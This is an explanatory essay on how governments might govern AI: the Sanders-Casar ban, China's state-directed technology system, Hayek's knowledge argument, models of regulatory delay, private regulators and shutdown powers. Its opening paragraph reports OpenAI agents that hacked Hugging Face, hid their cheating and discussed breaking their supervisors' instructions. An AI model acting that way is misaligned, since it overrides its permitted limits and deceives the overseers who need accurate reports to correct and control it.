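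The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits. There is some evidence for this. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 tried to hide their cheating and told one another they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but read literally, it could ban many existing models. People who think those models are already dangerous may not see that as a flaw.

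Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies, wants an AI agency and would consider a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. A ban in the United States would not stop anyone elsewhere. The Sanders-Casar bill tells the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but it doesn't delay the American ban until they are reached.

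Chernobyl weakens the case for putting a dangerous technology wholly under state control. The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected the reactor that exploded in 1986, and no independent regulator, insurer or court could stop it. The department that Sanders and Casar propose would avoid much of this problem because it would restrict private companies instead of building AI itself.

### Military secrecy and rivalry

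A government may also take control because it fears that a rival will get a weapon first and can keep secrets more easily in its own laboratories. China's leaders did this in the 1950s, when the country was very poor. Cheung (2025), in *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, describes how they put most of the available money into a few projects, above all nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. In 1962 they created a special commission to oversee these projects. China tested its first atomic bomb two years later, though it produced few of the weapons it had learned to design.

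Economic growth became the priority after Mao, and funding for such programmes fell sharply. Funding recovered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. China's leaders then started and directly oversaw an urgent programme to develop weapons that could keep American forces at a distance.

The United States has reacted to China in a similar way. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence before China does. The commission described artificial general intelligence as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead make it a crime to build such AI.

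Congress has not set up such a programme. But in November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared in his order to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Under the order, the Department of Energy must combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. This is much more modest than the commission's proposal. The government is directing its own laboratories and working with private companies, and it has not taken over the firms that build the leading models. According to Roll Call, Trump again called AI a race in September 2026 and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

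One problem with this argument is that secrecy makes it hard to check whether the race is real. American scientists built the first atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get one. By the end of 1944 American investigators had found that the German programme was far behind, but the Manhattan Project continued.

One government's programme also gives its rivals a reason to start their own. Cheung credits the United States with great success from a market-led approach, but still recommends a cabinet-level science and technology department to help it compete with China. Rivalry can justify directing development, but it is a much weaker reason to expect the government to control the dangers well. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission was in such a hurry to show progress that it approved a reactor despite its own advisers' doubts about safety.

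### Catching up with richer countries

In a 1962 book, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries which industrialise late tend to rely more on large banks and the state. They need to raise a lot of money quickly for industries that richer countries already have. They also have the advantage of seeing which technologies work.

Suppose a country can try five chip designs, and nobody knows which will work. If each has a 30% chance of success with a fifth of the money, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. If putting all the money into one design raises its chance to only 60%, the country should fund all five. But if a richer country has already shown that one design works, and putting all the money into copying it gives a 95% chance of success, central direction looks better.

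China's "new whole-nation system" is the clearest current example of this approach. The Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed it in October 2019, as the United States began to restrict Chinese access to advanced technology. A party commission chaired by Xi Jinping adopted detailed guidance in September 2022. Xi told the meeting that socialism could "mobilize resources to accomplish major initiatives", but he also wanted to make full use of the market, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses improving system for achieving breakthroughs in core technologies* (2022).

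The party's leaders choose the main goals, and since 2023 a Central Science and Technology Commission has decided which large projects will serve them. State-owned companies lead about two dozen national consortia, which bring in universities and private firms. Cheung explains that the system differs from Mao's version mainly in that teams from different industries can compete for the work and the government wants private investors to help pay for it. For the Chang'e-4 moon mission, for example, officials accepted research bids from outside the aerospace industry. Local governments and companies have also organised thousands of looser consortia of their own.

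The *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) called for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and other fields. China's legislature passed the resulting five-year plan in March 2026. An article from the party journal *Qiushi*, published in English by China Daily (2025), explains the motive by comparing a country that lacks core technologies to a house on "borrowed foundations", which someone else could tear down.

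The results so far are mixed. In 2018 a newspaper close to China's science ministry listed 35 important technologies that other countries controlled. By 2023, according to Chinese media, the list had shrunk to 14. Chinese engineers expected many industries that lagged in 2019, such as robots and civilian aircraft, to be among the world's advanced by 2030, but expected chips, industrial software and aircraft engines to remain behind.

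Central direction may also become less useful as China catches up. A researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) said that five years earlier, Chinese policymakers were still thinking mainly about catching up. Many researchers saw more confidence in the new plan. A leading country has nobody to copy, so it has more reason to support several approaches at once.

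The European Union is trying to catch up too. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres that companies and governments would fund jointly. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven centres at a cost of about €30 billion. The EU is choosing which facilities to support, but researchers and companies will decide which models to train there. The Commission therefore has to predict the demand for computing power correctly, but not which kind of AI will succeed.

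### Distrust of courts and companies

A government may prefer central direction because powerful people can sway the alternatives. Djankov and colleagues use this to explain why France and England developed different legal systems in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Local lords in France could influence local courts, so the king needed judges who depended on him. England was more peaceful, so it could leave more decisions to juries. The French system offered less protection against the king in return for more protection against the lords.

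Sen. Bernie Sanders makes a similar argument about technology companies. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. Casar adds that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair criticism of the September 2026 accord, though the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme came close.

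However, people who can sway a judge may also be able to sway a minister. The American robber barons bribed legislators as well as judges. Djankov and colleagues report that poorer countries often regulate new businesses more heavily than richer ones, with no measurable improvement in product quality. They argue that officials in these countries often abuse their powers, so a country with weak courts may need less regulation. A central agency is most useful where it is harder to corrupt than the courts, as some American regulators probably were around 1900.

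Some governments also never made a deliberate choice. Colonial powers and conquerors brought their legal systems with them, and former French colonies still tend to regulate more than former British ones. In a sample of 63 countries, where starting a business required more procedures, courts also tended to be more formal and employment laws stricter, with correlations of about 0.6. Such consistency would be surprising if each government had chosen the best approach for each activity separately.

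### Keeping power

The institutional possibility frontier shows which mix of private and state control would do the least harm, but rulers may not want that mix. Djankov and colleagues also consider the possibility that rulers choose institutions to stay in power and get rich. State-owned companies let politicians reward supporters with jobs. Regulations can protect established firms from competitors, and the officials who enforce them can collect bribes or political support in return. Socialism is the extreme case, because it makes the whole population depend on a small elite for its living.

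This explanation doesn't always predict more central control. In the 1990s, some of Russia's richest businessmen influenced President Yeltsin's government and preferred weak institutions, because disorder made it easier for them to enrich themselves.

Djankov and colleagues also warn against blaming politics for every bad institution. Voters can push governments towards better ones, and rival groups can bargain over limits on power, as the English barons and their king did in Magna Carta. Over the last thousand years, European regions governed by merchants built better institutions and had faster urban growth than those governed by absolute princes.

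A ruler's public reasons can be very hard to tell from private ones. In 2003, Djankov and colleagues saw President Putin's early rule as a move to reduce disorder, even though it meant "some growth in dictatorship". Putin later removed nearly every check on his power, which makes a private motive seem more likely. One useful test is whether leaders accept limits on the new powers, such as an expiry date or review by a court they do not control, because a government that only fears a dangerous technology has little reason to refuse them.

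Governments often keep power partly by controlling information. China blocks many foreign websites, and its technology companies carry out surveillance and censorship for the state. In return, according to Bradford, the government at first regulated the companies lightly.

Bradford's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* gives several reasons why other governments have adopted parts of this system. Some want tools for watching their citizens, and many saw American social media companies as a threat to their rule. Others mainly need affordable equipment. A Chinese state bank lent Pakistan $124.7 million and waived most of the interest after Pakistan chose the Chinese company Huawei to supply its 5G network. Buying Chinese technology is therefore weak evidence that a government wants Chinese-style control. Democratic governments can also want more information than they admit. In 2013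 Edward Snowden revealed that the United States was running a vast surveillance programme, often with help from its technology companies.

Defenders of one-party rule argue that leaders who don't face elections can plan for the long term, and that careful selection produces competent and responsible ones. Dongxian Jiang, who teaches Chinese studies at Fordham University, disputes this in a book excerpt published by The Wire China. On a train near the Communist Party's summer resort, Jiang met two people who had petitioned the government for years over lost employment rights and an unpaid pension. Officials had harassed them for it. Local passengers thought an extra identity check at the station was meant to keep such petitioners away from the leaders.

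Two people's stories cannot show how often this happens. But a leader who never meets petitioners also has trouble learning what has gone wrong, and Zhang blames this for much of the delay in regulating Alibaba. Controlling information can therefore protect a leader's position while making it harder to govern a technology well.

### Credit for visible action

A national programme gives a leader something to announce and, if it succeeds, something to celebrate. Johnson writes in *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* that Xi has credited the new whole-nation system with China's Chang'e-4 and Chang'e-5 moon missions. But Chang'e-4 landed on the far side of the moon in January 2019, nine months before the Central Committee endorsed the system. That mission may show what Chinese state programmes can do, but it isn't evidence that the newer arrangements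 work better.

Large facilities are also easier to count than good research. China built 33 big science projects between 1960 and 2010 and expected to have more than 70 by the end of 2025. That would be more than the United States has, but Cheung reports that only a few are world class.

Elected politicians can get credit for proposing something even if it never happens. The Sanders-Casar bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much smaller measures. Axios suggests the bill shows that Sanders sees an audience for far more aggressive AI policy. The proposal may still be sincere, since a politician can believe in a popular idea. Visible action by one department can also help voters, who can blame it for a failure more easily than they could blame a dozen agencies. But politicians usually get credit for announcing a programme years before anyone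 can judge its results.

### Can the centre know enough?

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument against central direction in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge needed to run an economy is about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which supplier is unreliable. This knowledge is spread across many people, and much of it changes before they could report it to a planner.

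Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. A planner would have to find out what had happened, work out who could best do without tin and tell them to cut back.

China's recent industrial policy offers some support for this argument. Chatham House's *China’s Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction* (2025) describes fierce competition among manufacturers that has led to oversupply and price wars. It also describes companies turning repeatedly to state banks for bailouts. Falling prices should discourage companies from expanding, but a bailout lets them expand anyway. China's leaders now want provinces to avoid copying one another's industries. Private investors can also build too much,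 so oversupply alone does not prove that the planners lacked knowledge.

Hayek was writing about planning a whole economy, and a government can control some technologies while knowing much less. The Atomic Energy Commission didn't need to know what every manufacturer was doing, because only a few enormous plants could make material for a bomb. Training the most advanced AI models similarly requires large data centres full of specialised chips, which few companies make. A government can find these facilities, count the chips and require a licence to use them. This is a good reply to Hayek when the aim is to restrict development, but a weaker one when the aim is to direct it, because officials can't work out which research will succeed from knowing where the chips are.

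Even finding the facilities may get harder. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips, each of which uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. The data centre would need 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If better methods halve the number of chips needed each year, after five years the same model would take about 3,100 chips and less than 5 megawatts. Inspectors would then have to check many more buildings. The trained model is also a file that others can copy, much like the encryption programs that the United States failed to contain in the 1990s.

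## Does faster governance control a technology better?

Acting sooner helps when a technology is already doing serious harm, or when officials can easily correct a mistaken rule. In other cases a government may do better to wait until it knows more. Nobody has measured how long it should wait, but a simple model shows what the answer depends on.

### How long should a government wait?

The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a government can adopt one rule after waiting $T$ months, and the technology does harm worth $h$ in each of those months. If the government acted today, it would have a probability $p$ of choosing the wrong rule, at a cost of $K$. As people learn about the technology, that probability falls at a rate $r$ per month. The expected cost of waiting is then

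$hT + pKe^{-rT}$

Waiting raises the first term, the harm done during the delay, and lowers the second, the expected cost of a mistake. Another month is worth waiting for as long as it lowers the second term by more than $h$. The gain and the loss are equal when $h = rpKe^{-rT}$, so the best delay is

$\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{rpK}{h}$

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose a wrong rule would cost $100 million, the chance of choosing one today is 50%, and that chance falls by about 10% a month. If the technology does $1 million of harm a month, the best delay is about 16 months, by which time the chance of a mistake has fallen to 10%. If it does $5 million of harm a month, the government should act at once. The table shows the total expected cost in each case:

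| Monthly harm | Act now | Wait 16 months | Wait 29 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50 million | $26 million | $32 million |
| $5 million | $50 million | $90 million | $148 million |

The last column uses Public Citizen's average of 2.4 years (29 months) for a large federal rule. Being that slow does little extra damage when the harm is mild but a great deal when it is serious. Even in the mild case, a government that takes 29 months to make a rule should start immediately, because the rule will still arrive 13 months later than ideal.

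Faster learning can lengthen or shorten the time a government should wait before acting. In the mild case, a government with a learning rate of 0.02 or less should act now, because waiting would teach it too little. The best delay is about 18 months at a rate of 0.05 but only about six months at 0.5, because the government soon knows enough.

The cost of a wrong rule depends heavily on how long it takes to correct. At $4 million a month, a wrong rule costs $100 million if officials take 25 months to correct it, but only $20 million if they take five. If they could correct it in five months, the government should act at once even in the mild case, at an expected cost of $10 million instead of $26 million. This supports Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can correct.

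### What does the model leave out?

The most serious omission is irreversible harm. A disaster that would cost $4 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each month adds $4 million to the expected monthly harm, which alone would eliminate the 16-month wait. But an average counts every loss as if it could eventually be made good, and some can't be. Vermeer points out that once secrecy about nuclear weapons had failed, nobody could restore it. Publishing the file of a dangerous AI model would be just as irreversible.

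Mistaken rules can do lasting damage too, as the American limits on encryption did.

The model also assumes that knowledge accumulates and that a good rule stays good. When a technology changes quickly, some of what officials learned last year may no longer apply. If learning reduces the chance of a mistake by 10% a month and changes in the technology raise it by 8%, the net reduction is only 2% a month, and waiting is no longer worthwhile. Acting now doesn't solve the problem either, because the rule will soon need revising.

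Finally, a government can learn by acting. Requiring companies to report accidents costs them fairly little, and officials learn from the reports what a stricter rule should cover. The model has only one rule, so it cannot represent a government that adopts a cheap rule early and an expensive one later.

### Are faster rules more likely to fail in court?

American court decisions provide some evidence on whether speed makes rules worse. Carrigan and Mills measured the time between an agency sending a proposed rule to the White House and issuing the final rule. Courts were over 7 percentage points more likely to set aside some part of a rule if the agency had finished it one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) sooner.

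Although speed and defeat are linked, haste may not be the cause. Potter argues in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* that agencies choose their timing strategically. For example, an agency might rush a controversial rule through before an election, but opponents would probably have sued over that rule however long it took.

Some fast rules may also lose in court because they explain too little. Judges expect a detailed account of an agency's reasoning. The mixed teams that finish rules sooner also seem to write less detailed ones, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Organizing Agencies to Promulgate Rules* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study. If that is why some fast rules lose, agencies could write fuller explanations and keep much of the speed.

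A defeat in court also doesn't prove that a rule was bad, since a judge may reject a sensible rule over a procedural error. An extra 7 percentage points of risk of defeat may also be worth taking. If each defeat delays protection by seven years, the time OSHA needed to issue a permanent benzene standard after losing in court, the extra risk adds an average delay of about six months. A faster process that saves more than six months would therefore still protect people sooner on average. This estimate leaves out what companies spend on complying with a rule that a court later overturns.

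The reform of formerly communist economies provides a broader comparison. Djankov and colleagues think early debates about it overrated speed, and they conclude that how well the new institutions worked mattered more. But Cuba and Belarus, which did not reform, stagnated, so the evidence doesn't support waiting indefinitely. The most successful reformers in Central Europe had deeply divided governments, although many economists had expected united ones to do better. These countries differed in many other ways, and economic reform differs from controlling a technology.

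### Is there value in waiting?

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) defends delay with an idea from finance. A company with a "real option" has the right to make an investment but doesn't have to make it now, which is valuable because the company can learn more before committing itself. Rinehart argues that a regulator has a similar option and gives some of it up by acting early.

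Suppose a rule costs $40 million. It will prevent $100 million of harm if a technology proves dangerous and nothing if it proves safe, and the two are equally likely. Adopting the rule now gives an average gain of $10 million ($50 million minus $40 million). If the government waits a year, it will find out whether the technology is dangerous, but a dangerous technology will do $20 million of the harm in the meantime. The government then adopts the rule only if the technology is dangerous, which gains $40 million ($80 million minus $40 million) half the time, or $20 million on average, twice the gain from acting now.

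But that assumes the government can still act a year later. If growing companies have become so influential that the rule would have only a one in four chance of passing, waiting is worth $5 million and acting now is better. Kornbluh thinks AI is in this position and warns that the chance to control it is shrinking.

Nuclear history gives this reply some support. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, found that governments seriously considered radical plans for international control only between 1944 and 1951. Toby Ord draws another warning from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. If secrets leak as quickly from AI laboratories, a leading developer that postpones safety work until its systems are powerful will have rivals close behind and little time to do that work.

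Rinehart answers that waiting does not leave AI unregulated, because there are already consumer protection laws, product recalls and more than 500 relevant federal rules, standards and other documents. This is a good answer for fraud or faulty products. For the most extreme risks, he argues that detecting a danger matters more than preventing it. But detection helps only if someone has time to respond, and officials may not hear about the danger without a reporting law. Rinehart accepts that waiting leaves companies uncertain about what the law will require.

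The option argument is strongest when an agency already has the power to act. If no agency does, the legislature may need years to act once it knows what is wrong. The argument therefore supports passing a law now that lets an agency act later.

### What can past technologies show?

History can mislead because people remember the cases that went badly. Suppose governments were slow to control 50 technologies, and five of them led to disaster. If historians wrote about all five disasters but only five of the other 45 cases, slow control would seem to fail half the time, when it failed one time in ten.

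Researchers also choose cases for reasons that have little to do with getting a fair sample. Vermeer studied four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. That is sensible in a report for policymakers, but it cannot show how governance usually turns out. The four also differ a great deal:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
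|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column describes genetic engineering around the time of the Asilomar conference, whose organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda.

No two columns match, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. For example, the United States controlled encryption less successfully than bomb materials. This may be because anyone can copy a program, or because businesses wanted strong encryption while plutonium had very few buyers. Vermeer's definition of failure also makes slowness hard to see. It counts a bad outcome only if someone broke through existing controls, so it would leave out harm done before any controls existed.

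Vermeer concludes that no past technology is a perfect guide to AI. International controls like those on nuclear technology might suit dangerous AI that needs enormous resources. For dangerous AI that is easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests looking to genetic engineering. A model could quickly move from the first group to the second if somebody stole and published it.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them acknowledge the limits of the method. There has been only one nuclear age, nobody can test how different policies would have changed it, and the surviving records may be biased. AI is also software, develops faster than nuclear technology did and comes mostly from private companies. Hatz still finds the comparison useful for describing rivalry between states, warning against plans that failed and making ambitious proposals easier to discuss, none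 of which requires the technologies to be alike. But Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI, which probably excluded some that saw little to learn from the comparison.

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. The 1974 pause shows that scientists can sometimes restrain themselves before a disaster, and the Atomic Energy Act shows that Congress can pass a major technology law within a year. Röhrlich also values history as a way to test simple analogies. It is much harder to learn from a few cases how often a policy works or how much harm a faster one would have prevented.

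### Can a fast rule be easy to correct?

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. In the model's mild case, a wrong rule that expired after 12 months would cost $48 million instead of $100 million, and the best delay would fall from 16 months to about nine. Emergency court orders are already both fast and temporary, normally lasting no more than 14 days.

But expiry dates also end good rules, and companies may put off expensive changes if they expect a rule to lapse. Expiry dates therefore suit a temporary pause better than a requirement to rebuild a factory.

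A legislature can also decide in advance what officials may do in a particular event. In November 2026 advisers to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model in an emergency. Developers would need verified procedures for shutting their models down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. These are still recommendations, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

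Such a power could cut decision time to hours, but someone has to notice the emergency first. California's existing law set its threshold for reporting incidents too high to cover the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. A threshold set too low would cause false alarms. A monitor that gave one on 1% of days would give about 18 in five years. The state would therefore need a quick way to review and lift its orders, perhaps within days, as with emergency court orders. A shutdown order would also do little about copies of a model already on other people's computers.

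### Could private regulators keep up?

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set the results they want and license private firms to work out how to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these private regulators. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency, and the government would check their results and could revoke their licences. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

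One example concerns the danger that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would license firms to test models by trying to get such help from them. At first, an expert group would judge whether a firm's tests justified "high confidence" that a model was safe. It could add precise measures later, as experts learned more. A private regulator could presumably change its tests within weeks, without the procedures that slow a government agency.

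China has produced detailed tests quickly through a more centralised process. Hadfield and Clark describe a standard that requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. They add that nobody yet knows how this affects the systems' quality or cost.

Private regulators may go easy on the companies that pay them. Suppose a regulator earns $2 million a year from each of ten clients. Ignoring one client's failings protects $2 million of that income, but a regulator that lost its licence for doing so would lose all $20 million. Being strict is more profitable if the chance of losing the licence is above 10%. With only two clients, the chance would have to be above 50%. Few companies build the most advanced AI, so the government would have to watch their regulators very closely.

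Hadfield and Clark recognise these problems. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation authority had too little money to oversee Boeing properly before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of the proposal, concludes that incentives for vigilance help such a market improve safety. But it assumes the government can make every AI company use a regulator, which is the hardest part politically.

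California took a first step on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for independent organisations to check AI systems and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, while a software trade association feared that California would have a separate system while national and international standards were still developing. The November recommendations would go further by making independent testing compulsory.

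Hadfield and Clark first published their idea in December 2019, so it took nearly seven years to influence a law. The register is not due until January 2029, almost 28 months after Newsom signed the law. A large federal rule usually takes about that long, though Newsom has told agencies to hurry. Private regulators might act quickly once they exist, but a government has to set up the system well before it needs them to.

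### What would Kornbluh's proposal change?

Kornbluh's plan, published on 30 November 2026, draws on several bills and on California's recommendations. Congress would write companies' main duties into law, and a company would have to prove that a model met safety standards before releasing it. Experts would write the standards by a fixed deadline, which is six months in a plan from Senator Mark Kelly. If the agency in charge missed its deadlines, default rules would take effect automatically, as Congress once arranged for hazardous waste. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the law.

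The automatic default is probably the part that would speed up the process most. American agencies often miss deadlines, and companies that dislike a rule usually gain from the delay. A strict default would give those companies a reason to want the agency to finish. But Congress would have to write the default before the experts had done their work. Companies would still prefer delay if the default were too lenient, and one that was too strict could stop useful products that the finished standards would have allowed.

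If companies bore the burden of proof, uncertainty would delay a model's release instead of the government's response. The effect would depend on the standard of proof. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Under a demanding standard, such models could not be released at all, which supporters of the plan might welcome.

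Writing duties into statute would also protect them from some court challenges, because judges can reject an agency's rule, but not a statute, for being badly explained. This protection matters more now that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law.

Writing the duties into law would make them slower to revise, because Congress would have to correct any mistake in the duties themselves. For comparison, the widest reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lasted 25 years. Kornbluh does not propose an expiry date, but adding one to the most detailed duties, while leaving technical limits to the agency, would make it easier to correct a law passed in a hurry.
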